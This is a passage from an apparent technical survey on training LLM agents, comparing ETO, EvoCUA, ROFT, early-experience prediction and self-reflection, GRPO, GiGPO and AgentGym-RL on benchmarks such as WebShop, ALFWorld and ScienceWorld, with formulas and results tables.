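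ETO then trains the agent to make the expert's trajectory more probable relative to the agent's own. It uses the same loss as Agentic-DPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), but compares whole trajectories instead of single actions. Unlike AgentEvol, ETO needs a successful expert trajectory for every task the agent practises, so it doesn't replace demonstrations, though it makes better use of them.

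Song and colleagues tested ETO on Llama-2 7B. The table shows average rewards out of 100. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld tests used variations that were absent from training.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Demonstrations and own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO after demonstrations | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

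Training on the agent's own successes added little, which fits the AgentGym result for practice on tasks that already have demonstrations. ETO helped more, but in WebShop and ScienceWorld, results improved for only two rounds and then declined. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting from repeatedly comparing the agent's attempts with the same expert trajectories.

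Other researchers had less success training on failures. Xi and colleagues added DPO on failed attempts to AgentEvol, and scores fell in all four environments they tested, for example from 65.0 to 58.0 in TextCraft. Lan and colleagues tried ETO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in WebShop and got a success rate of 42.0%, below the 46.4% from imitating successful demonstrations. Song and colleagues had used a different base model and different WebShop demonstrations, which may explain some of the difference between the two teams' results.

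A more basic problem is that ETO treats every step of a failed attempt as bad. An agent might find the right product, choose the right colour and then order the wrong size. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 software trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. Its method uses another model to mark the steps worth copying. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, but their method needs a stronger teacher to correct the agent as it acts.

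Mistakes are difficult to find without such help. Song and colleagues tried comparing individual steps and used the final reward to judge which step was better. With ETO's usual settings, this cut the WebShop score to 8.3.

*AgentHER* (2026) changes the task to fit the attempt instead of judging whether the attempt succeeded. If an agent asked to buy sneakers for under 90 dollars buys a pair for 95, its attempt can become a demonstration of how to buy sneakers for under 100 dollars. Even a task that the agent never solves can therefore provide training data, as long as the method can identify what the agent achieved and write an instruction that fits.

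### What happens without the first demonstrations

Song and colleagues also tested what the initial demonstrations contribute. Without first training Llama-2 7B on them, they had it practise in WebShop and learn only from its own attempts. For ETO, they compared pairs of the agent's attempts instead of using expert trajectories.

| Training in WebShop | Without initial imitation | With initial imitation |
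|---|---|---|
| No practice | 17.9 | 63.1 |
| Own successes | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| ETO | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Own successes, then ETO | 51.2 | not tested |

Practice alone raised the average reward from 17.9 to 51.2, about two thirds of the way to the best result with demonstrations. But imitating demonstrations without practice did better. ETO alone made the agent worse, perhaps because it compared one poor attempt with another. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two attempts, so it can fall even when both become less likely.

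WebShop was a favourable environment for this test because the untrained model already earned some partial credit and the prompt still contained one worked example. In ALFWorld, the untrained model scored 0, so it would have had no successful attempts of its own to imitate. Demonstrations seem to matter most for getting the agent to its first successes.

A stronger model may need fewer demonstrations. EvoCUA starts with only about 1,000 trajectories, generated with existing models such as OpenCUA, to teach the agent the available actions and a pattern of reasoning. Xue and colleagues found that training on too many demonstrations at this stage made the agent harder to improve later.

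### Combining successes and failures in EvoCUA

After this short start, EvoCUA trains on the agent's successes and then on its failures. For each failure, it finds the first step where the agent departed from a successful attempt at the same or an equivalent task while the computer was still in a matching state. It then uses a DPO loss to train the agent to prefer the better action at that step.

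The method also creates a training example for the situation after the mistake, which teaches the agent to stop, describe the unexpected screen and plan a way back. In the microwave example, the agent would practise responding to E1, which never appears in the expert's recordings. Other models write some of these corrections, so EvoCUA doesn't learn only from its own behaviour.

The 32-billion-parameter version solved 56.7% of OSWorld, compared with 45.0% for OpenCUA-72B. Xue and colleagues measured how much each stage added, in percentage points:

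| Stage | Gain |
|---|---|
| Adding missing mouse and keyboard actions | 4.8 |
| About 1,000 initial trajectories | 2.6 |
| Own successes | 3.1 |
| Comparisons with failures | 3.2 |
| A second round of both | 1.9 |

Failures contributed about as much as successes, but the largest single gain came from a better set of actions, including holding down Shift while clicking. The training also lowered the model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, from 78.1 to 68.1. Xue and colleagues blame the general-purpose data they mixed in, which lacked the long reasoning the original model had learned to produce.

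### Training on explanations of attempts

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on its own explanations of its attempts. In this method, called ROFT, the agent attempts a software task, reads a record of the attempt, including any test feedback, and explains which decision mattered, what the evidence was and what to do differently. The training loss covers only this explanation, so the agent isn't trained on its successful actions or on comparisons with failures. The agent can't see the explanation at its next attempt, so any benefit must come from its changed weights.

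Light and colleagues used ROFT to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 767 tasks that it solved only some of the time. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.0% after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. The final scores differ by only five tasks out of 500, so the shorter training time is the more convincing result. ROFT needs no expert and no filter to select successful attempts, although the agent can still see from the test feedback whether it succeeded.

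ROFT might be able to learn from tasks the agent never solves, because failures also produce explanations. Light and colleagues chose two tasks that the model had failed in all 64 attempts and trained a separate copy on each. After 40 updates, the success rates were 1.75% and 3.29%.

These results are promising, but 64 failures don't rule out a small chance of success before training. An agent with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement is clearer on a third task, which the model solved in 2 of 64 attempts (about 3%) before training and in about 12% of attempts afterwards.

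## Learning from the consequences of actions without a reward

Self-training needs a verifier, and outside benchmarks there often isn't one. When an agent submits an online form, for example, a thank-you page may appear without showing whether the agent entered the right date of birth or ticked the right box. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why reinforcement learning is hard to apply to websites. In tasks with many tool calls, the outcome may also come late or be ambiguous, so it is hard to tell which calls were mistakes.

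Even without a reward, the environment responds to every action. Entering an impossible date brings up an error message, and clicking the wrong link opens the wrong page. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called early experience, which trains the agent on these responses. It starts from expert demonstrations but needs no reward for the actions the agent tries.

### Trying other actions along the expert's path

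At each step of a demonstration, the agent proposes $K$ actions that differ from the expert's. A program carries out each one from the expert's situation and records the next observation. If $c_t$ is the expert's history and $a_t^j$ is the $j$-th alternative, this produces the dataset

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(c_t, a_t^j, o_t^j)\},$$

where $o_t^j$ is the observation that follows. The agent doesn't continue from there. The program moves on to the expert's next step and repeats the process.

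In one WebShop example, a user requests blue wireless Bluetooth headphones under $130. The expert has searched and opened the page for a children's pair at $24.99, where the colours include "blue with ears" and "non-ears blue". The expert clicks "non-ears blue", but could instead have gone back to the search results or clicked Buy Now, among other actions. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 122,954 recorded steps from 15,464 expert decisions in WebShop, counting the expert's own steps.

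The program chose some of these alternatives at random instead of taking them from the agent. In WebShop, it added up to five random valid actions at each step. For the prediction data in ALFWorld, it drew all eight alternatives at random from the list of permitted actions. Random actions cover more of what the environment can do, but some of the effort goes to mistakes the agent would never make.

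The method also has to return to the same situation before trying each alternative action. On a live website, trying five ways of completing a form could mean submitting five applications. Early experience therefore needs a copy of the environment where mistakes are harmless, even though it doesn't need a reward.

The demonstrations also sometimes depended on rewards. For WebArena, SearchQA and Tau-Bench, Zhang and colleagues kept only successful expert trajectories, which required a way to check whether each one had succeeded.

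### Predicting the next observation

One use of the data, implicit world modelling, trains the agent to predict what each action leads to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_{j=0}^{K} \log p_\theta(o_t^j \mid c_t, a_t^j).$$

Here $j=0$ is the expert's own action, which the training set also includes. The method is called "implicit" because the same weights $\theta$ learn both to predict and to act, without a separate simulator. After one pass through the predictions, training continues with ordinary imitation of the expert.

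In the headphones example, the agent learns to predict a short summary of the next page. Clicking a colour leaves it on the product page, going back shows the list of results, and clicking Buy Now brings up an order confirmation. An agent that expects the confirmation has a reason to choose the colour first. (WebShop's confirmation page also displays the score, but the summary in the example leaves out its value.)

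*Don't Mask the Environment* also trained agents on observations, but only on those that followed the recorded actions. Those observations can't distinguish the two kitchens whose demonstrations were identical. A single extra step distinguishes them, because if the agent tries Quick Heat where the expert closed the microwave door, the mug heats only in kitchen A. If the agent presses Start with the door open, it learns to expect E1 but not how to recover from it, because recovery would take a second step.

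### Explaining why the expert's action was better

The other use, self-reflection, gives the model the expert's action, the alternatives and the observation that followed each one. The model then writes an explanation $e$ of why the expert's action was the best choice, and training teaches it to produce the explanation and the action from the history alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reflect}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(c_t,\, e,\, a_t)} \log \pi_\theta(e, a_t \mid c_t).$$

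This is the imitation loss with the explanation in place of the expert's thought. Zhang and colleagues mix these examples with the original demonstrations.

For the headphones, the model explains that "non-ears blue" meets the colour requirement, while going back to the results makes no progress towards it. This is a sensible lesson about checking the customer's conditions. But the explanation also rejects "blue with ears" because it may not be the desired style, even though the customer said nothing about ears. The model is prompted to justify the expert's choice, so it has to give a reason against another action even when that action is equally good.

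The model would also have to defend the expert's action when an alternative was better. In kitchen A, it would have to explain why closing the door by hand was preferable to Quick Heat, even though Quick Heat is faster. For WebArena, Zhang and colleagues discarded explanations that favoured a different action, and ended up with 3,190 explanations for 7,044 expert decisions. In both versions of early experience, the agent learns to take only the expert's action. It may understand its environment better, but the training gives it no direct way to find a better strategy than the expert's.

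### Gains in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, except for SearchQA, where the score measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

| Environment | Imitation | With prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
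| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner, planning trips on a budget | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3, multi-turn tool use | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench, retail customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA, questions needing several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions beat imitation in every environment with every model, but the gains varied widely. The 3-billion-parameter Llama had both the largest gain, 18.4 points with prediction on WebShop (from 41.8% to 60.2%), and the smallest, 0.6 points with self-reflection on SearchQA. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so the rise from 4.9% to 8.5% there means six more tasks completed. Models with about 70 billion parameters also improved on WebArena-Lite, for example from 12.7% to 17.6% with prediction, but they still failed most tasks.

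Prediction helped most where actions have regular consequences, as in WebShop. Self-reflection was strongest in TravelPlanner, where the agent has to weigh several conditions that a plan must satisfy at once.

### Unfamiliar tasks and fewer demonstrations

On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the 8-billion-parameter imitator's success rate fell to 63.3%, while the agent that had also learned to predict reached 78.1%. This 14.8-point gain was nearly three times the gain on familiar tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 3.1 points. In BFCLv3, the unfamiliar tasks leave out a function or detail the agent needs, or surround it with irrelevant data. On these tasks, self-reflection raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.7% to only 8.0%.

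Early experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In WebShop, using it with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitating all 1,571, and in ALFWorld half were enough. A developer could therefore save most of the cost of recording people in WebShop, if running the shop thousands of extra times is cheap.

The best number of alternatives depends on how the agent uses them. Prediction kept improving as $K$ increased, since every new action reveals something about the environment, but self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger set sometimes includes other actions that lead to success, which makes the contrast with the expert less clear. They add that current models struggle to compare many outcomes at once.

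### Explanations and comparisons without the outcomes

To test whether the observed outcomes matter, Zhang and colleagues also had the model explain the expert's actions without showing it any alternatives or their results. Training on these explanations lowered the success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. They attribute the drops to invented facts in the explanations. Training a model on explanations of actions can therefore lower its performance unless the explanations are based on observed outcomes.

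They also tried DPO, with the expert's actions as the preferred responses and the alternatives as the rejected ones. Training collapsed within tens of steps. The best scores before the collapse were 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, better than imitation but worse than early experience.

This result is less informative about DPO in general. Agentic-DPO, which adds the imitation loss to a similar comparison, nearly doubled success on τ-bench. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on pairs of expert and alternative actions, then with imitation and reinforcement learning. The model solved 41.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 39.5% without the DPO stage.

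### Adding a reward afterwards

In environments that do provide a reward, an agent can go on to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with the same settings from each starting point. The table gives success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Starting point | WebShop before | WebShop after | ALFWorld before | ALFWorld after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.0% | 0.8% | 25.0% | 83.6% |
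| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 93.8% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 58.6% | 91.4% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 98.5% |

Early experience kept its lead over imitation after reinforcement learning. In WebShop, prediction was 11.3 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 10.9 points ahead afterwards. But the reward contributed far more than early experience did. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 80.5%, while early experience alone stayed below 59%. A developer who has a reliable reward should use it, and early experience is then a better way than imitation to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning.

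### What happened when other teams tried it

Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, trained agents to reach states found by exploration. They used early experience as a baseline for this method and compared it with plain imitation of a stronger model's trajectories. The success rates below are averages over familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Model and environment | Before training | Imitation | Early experience |
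|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 33.5% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6% | 46.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 75.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5% | 48.4% | 43.6% |

Early experience did worse than imitation in three of the four settings. In ALFWorld, it left the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse than it had been before any training.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Lei and colleagues tested only self-reflection, so their results are not evidence about prediction. They drew the alternative actions from the list of permitted actions, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the model's own proposals where these were valid. Their models were also newer and, before training, solved a much larger share of ALFWorld tasks than the 25.0% that Llama-3.1-8B had solved in the original study.

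The demonstrations may matter most. Lei and colleagues used 200 successful trajectories from Qwen-Plus, a stronger model, with its reasoning included. The original ALFWorld demonstrations contained 21,031 expert decisions without reasoning. An explanation written afterwards can add a lot to a bare action, but it may be a poor substitute for the reasoning that led a strong model to the action. Neither team tested this directly.

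Liu and colleagues also tested self-reflection. Each figure for the two models below is the average of three evaluation runs. ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the rest are success rates in percent.

| Environment | Qwen3-8B, imitation | Qwen3-8B, self-reflection | Olmo-3-7B, imitation | Olmo-3-7B, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 85.7 | 86.4 | 62.6 | 42.6 |
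| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 79.9 | 79.1 | 57.0 | 35.3 |
| WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, the differences were small, and only the WebShop gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Olmo-3-7B lost about 20 points in ALFWorld, but the smaller Qwen3-4B improved there from 85.0% to 88.6% on familiar tasks and from 83.6% to 88.1% on unfamiliar ones. The consistent gains in the original experiments therefore don't carry over to every model, at least for self-reflection.

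Comparing actions still seems to be useful for training. Liu and colleagues' own method shows the model the expert's action and one alternative in random order, and rewards it for picking the expert's, whatever reasoning it gives. The model is then trained to imitate the expert. This raised Qwen3-8B's ScienceWorld score from 21.9 to 32.9 and Olmo-3-7B's success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 62.6% to 74.5%. The reward comes from the demonstrations, so the environment doesn't have to score anything, but the method assumes the expert is always right.

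### Whether the predictions have to be correct

Prediction is supposed to help by teaching the agent how its environment works. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this assumption on related methods. One of them, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), rewards the agent when its prediction resembles the real next observation.

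Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with three different rewards. The first rewarded the model for predicting the true next observation, the second rewarded it for predicting a real observation from an unrelated step, and the third was decided by a coin flip. The table shows the results when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
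|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Observation from another step | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model much worse at predicting but preserved 89% of the gain in single-attempt success, while training on the coin flip preserved 73%. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations did worst, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for wrong observations and 14.3% for the coin flip.

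Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic habits, which an agent can acquire without learning anything new about kitchens. All three trained models considered alternatives more often and repeated themselves less. The share of steps on which no action was carried out fell from 63% to below 20%.

These experiments don't refute early experience, which trains directly on the text of the next observation and then imitates an expert. Imitation alone also teaches the basic habits, so those habits can't explain all of early experience's lead over imitation. But Zhang and colleagues did not test scrambled observations, which would show how much of the gain depends on accurate predictions.

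Some of the prediction agents' advantage may also have come from extra training. Zhang and colleagues report giving each method the same number of updates as imitation. In ALFWorld, however, imitation made two passes over 21,031 decisions, while prediction made one pass over 189,279 recorded steps before any imitation. The prediction pass alone therefore covered 4.5 times as many examples with the same batch size, which is hard to reconcile with an equal number of updates.

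### Predictions that matter for the decision

An agent that learns to predict the next page of a shop may be predicting dozens of details that have no bearing on which button to press. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the agent first state what it needs to know before acting. Their method then searches the recorded trajectories for relevant steps and trains the agent on an answer assembled from them. They report better results than with next-observation prediction in several environments.

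Other researchers have added prediction to reinforcement learning. *TAPO* (2026) combines a loss for predicting the next observation with the objective of earning more reward. *EnvRL* (2026) trains the agent to predict how an action changes the environment and to identify which action caused a given change. The weight on both tasks declines during training. EnvRL's observations come from the agent's own full attempts, so they include what happens well after a mistake. But the attempts also need a reward, which early experience was designed to avoid.

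### Going further than one step from the expert

In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) have the agent explore from its own mistakes instead of from situations the expert encountered. The agent reviews an attempt, picks the step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. A program restores the environment to that step, and the agent acts again with the lesson in its prompt, then continues from the result. The agent is trained to choose the revised action without seeing the lesson.

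In the microwave example, the agent could press Start too early, try something after E1, break the microwave, and go back to try something else. In early experience, the agent never explores that far. Because the training target is the agent's revised action, the agent isn't limited to what an expert did.

Ge and colleagues report that their method outperformed early experience. It raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 13.9 percentage points over the untrained model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, alternating the method with GRPO gave a single-attempt success rate 8 points higher than continuing with GRPO alone.

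The loss on revised actions is computed without checking that the revision worked, so the agent can learn another mistake from a mistaken lesson. To preserve what the agent can already do, Ge and colleagues also train it on its successful attempts, but identifying those attempts again requires a verifier.

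## Reinforcement learning from the outcome of whole attempts

With a verifier, an agent can learn from its failures as well as its successes, without needing an expert's action to compare with each mistake. Reinforcement learning does this by making the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

### The policy gradient

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for the agent's thoughts and actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations that follow. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on the weights $\theta$. The environment's terms therefore drop out of the gradient, which Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, use in this form:

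$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[r(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid c_t)\right].$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a quantity fastest. We can compute it without knowing how the microwave works, by running attempts, scoring them and averaging.

If the reward is 0 or 1, a step in this direction is a step of imitating the agent's current successes, as AgentEvol did. Reinforcement learning usually differs by subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all trajectories always add up to 1, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. Suppose the agent completes an easy chore in 90% of attempts. Without a baseline, training mostly reinforces what the agent already does. With $b = 0.9$,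 each success counts for only 0.1 and each failure for −0.9.

### How GRPO scores an attempt

PPO, the method in the ZeroHero experiments, trains a second network to supply the baseline. GRPO saves that network's memory and training by letting the agent attempt the same task $N$ times from the same starting point. The average reward of the group serves as the baseline, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

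$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_N)}.$$

If two of eight attempts put the tomato on the shelf, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes have the most influence.

Training then maximises

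$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has a positive advantage and had a probability of 0.10 during the attempt, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. The last term penalises divergence from a frozen reference model.

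Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. In their experiments, leaving out the division helped a little on harder tasks, such as WebShop, and made no clear difference on the others.

### When a group teaches nothing

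If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - (1-p)^N - p^N.$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 that give a signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
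| 30% | 94% | 8 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 104 |

An agent with a 1% success rate therefore learns nothing from about 92% of its groups, while one with a 30% rate learns nothing from about 6%. In the stage researchers call the cold start, an agent succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts. Partial credit, as in WebShop, can help because failed attempts may then earn different rewards.

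A low average success rate can hide types of task that the model solves more often. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 1.5% of the ScienceWorld tasks in the AgentGym-RL tests, but it solved 13% of those about animals' lifespans. If the training tasks are similar to the test tasks, a group of eight attempts at a lifespan task gives a signal about 68% of the time, so learning can start there.

### Finding the step that mattered

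GRPO has a credit assignment problem because it gives every step the advantage of its whole attempt. If the agent opens the microwave by mistake, then finds the tomato and finishes the chore, training makes opening the microwave more probable. If it washes the tomato correctly and then puts it on the wrong shelf, training discourages both steps. Over many attempts these errors average out, since washing the tomato is more common in successes than in failures, but this takes longer when attempts have more steps. An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, all with the same advantage.

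The direct solution would be to stop at every step, try several actions and play each one to the end, but this takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, needs less because it draws its comparisons from attempts the agent has already made. Eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, and an agent that goes in circles visits it several times in one attempt. GiGPO looks for these repeated situations after the attempts are over and compares the actions the agent took there.

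To compare the actions, GiGPO calculates a discounted return for each step, which is the final reward multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ for every step that remained:

$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t}\, r(\tau).$$

This is the form for a task that pays only at the end. The step-level advantage $A^S$ is the action's return minus the average return of all actions from the same situation, with or without division by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds it to the ordinary advantage of the attempt, $A^E$:

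$$A = A^E + \omega A^S.$$

Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and illustrate the method with a WebShop search page. In one attempt, the agent clicks the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another, it clicks Next Page from the same results and never finds a suitable product. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.95, that three steps remain after the first click and one after the second, and that these two attempts make up the whole group. Without division by the standard deviation, the choices on the search page score as follows:

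| Action on the search page | Return | Advantage of the attempt | Step-level advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Second item | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Next Page | 0 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same score. GiGPO scores the correct item higher, although the wrong one still gets a positive score. GiGPO can also penalize a good action. The agent may have been right to turn the page and then chosen badly on the next one, and only further attempts from the same page would show this.

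Feng and colleagues trained released Qwen2.5 models without an imitation stage, using groups of eight attempts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The GiGPO row is for the version without the division.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
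| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The comparisons added about half a second to a training iteration of 363 seconds. They were possible because more than 65% of the situations in ALFWorld came up more than once. Early in training, many repeats came from loops and invalid actions. Later, most situations came up six to eight times because all eight attempts followed similar routes.

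Matching situations is harder outside a simulator. If a live web page shows a new advertisement on every visit, no observations match and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) therefore groups free-text observations by similarity. Identical observations can also come from different situations. *TAPO* describes GiGPO as grouping steps by what the agent currently observes, but a closed refrigerator looks the same whether the tomato is still inside or already in the agent's hand.

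### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration that reinforcement learning can work without an imitation stage involved reasoning problems rather than agents. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer or code was correct and whether the response followed the required format. DeepSeek did not train the model on demonstrations of reasoning, but during training it began to check its own work, reconsider earlier steps and try other strategies.

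*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the version meant for users, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers, and applied reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek used the demonstrations to make the output presentable, since R1-Zero had learned to solve problems without them.

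Maths problems are an easier setting for reinforcement learning than kitchen tasks because the model writes one response and gets a score, with no observations in between and no environment to run. DeepSeek-V3-Base had also been trained on a large amount of mathematics, so some of its early attempts were correct.

### AgentGym-RL

Xi and colleagues tested whether the same approach works over many turns. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone in five environments: WebArena, a search task, the crafting game TextCraft, the grid world BabyAI, and ScienceWorld. They started from the released chat models, which could already follow instructions, so "from scratch" here means without demonstrations of the agent tasks.

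The number of turns that the agent was allowed had a large effect. In the search task, a limit of ten turns gave faster progress at first, but performance soon collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but levelled off early. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, the difficulty of assigning credit and habits that happened to coincide with success. Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages:

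$$h_1 < h_2 < \cdots < h_n,$$

where $h_k$ is the most turns an attempt may take in stage $k$. The agent learns short tasks first, when there are few steps to share the credit, and gets more room to explore later. The price is that a task needing eight turns can't succeed while the limit is five.

The table shows success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, with OpenAI's o3 for comparison.

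| Environment | Test tasks | Before training | Fixed limit | Limit raised in stages | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 50 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Search | 400 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 90 | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 200 | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

Reinforcement learning itself produced most of the improvement. Raising the limit in stages added 17 solved tasks in the search environment and 13 in ScienceWorld, but only two each in WebArena and TextCraft. Gains were largest in simulators with clear rules, where the same action always has the same consequence.

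The choice of algorithm also mattered. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 75% in TextCraft with GRPO but 28% with REINFORCE++, which doesn't compare attempts at the same task in groups. In the search task, the model trained with REINFORCE++ ended at 13.3%, no better than the 13.5% it started with.

In some of the results, an agent gets past a cold start by learning from easier tasks. TextCraft sorts its tasks by how many layers of ingredients the agent must craft. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 81% of tasks with one layer and none of the 25 with three. After training, it solved 72% of the three-layer tasks, even with the fixed limit. In ScienceWorld, it went from 0% to 59% on tasks about testing electrical conductivity.

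This did not always work. The trained models solved none of the chemistry tasks in ScienceWorld, although o3 and the untrained Llama-3.1-70B each solved 40% of them. On WebArena's forum and software-project sites, the best trained model solved 30% of the tasks, while o3 solved 80%.

In recorded attempts at one forum task, the untrained model kept clicking the same text until it ran out of turns, although nothing changed. The trained model reached a "Page not found" error, went back, searched for the forum and completed the task. But the trained model also scrolled and clicked needlessly after reaching the right page. In ScienceWorld, when an experiment didn't work, it sometimes answered from memory instead of finding out what had gone wrong. When it had to compare several animals, it examined only one. Xi and colleagues trained and tested each skill in the same environment and left transfer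 to unfamiliar tools and environments for later work.

### What a short imitation stage adds

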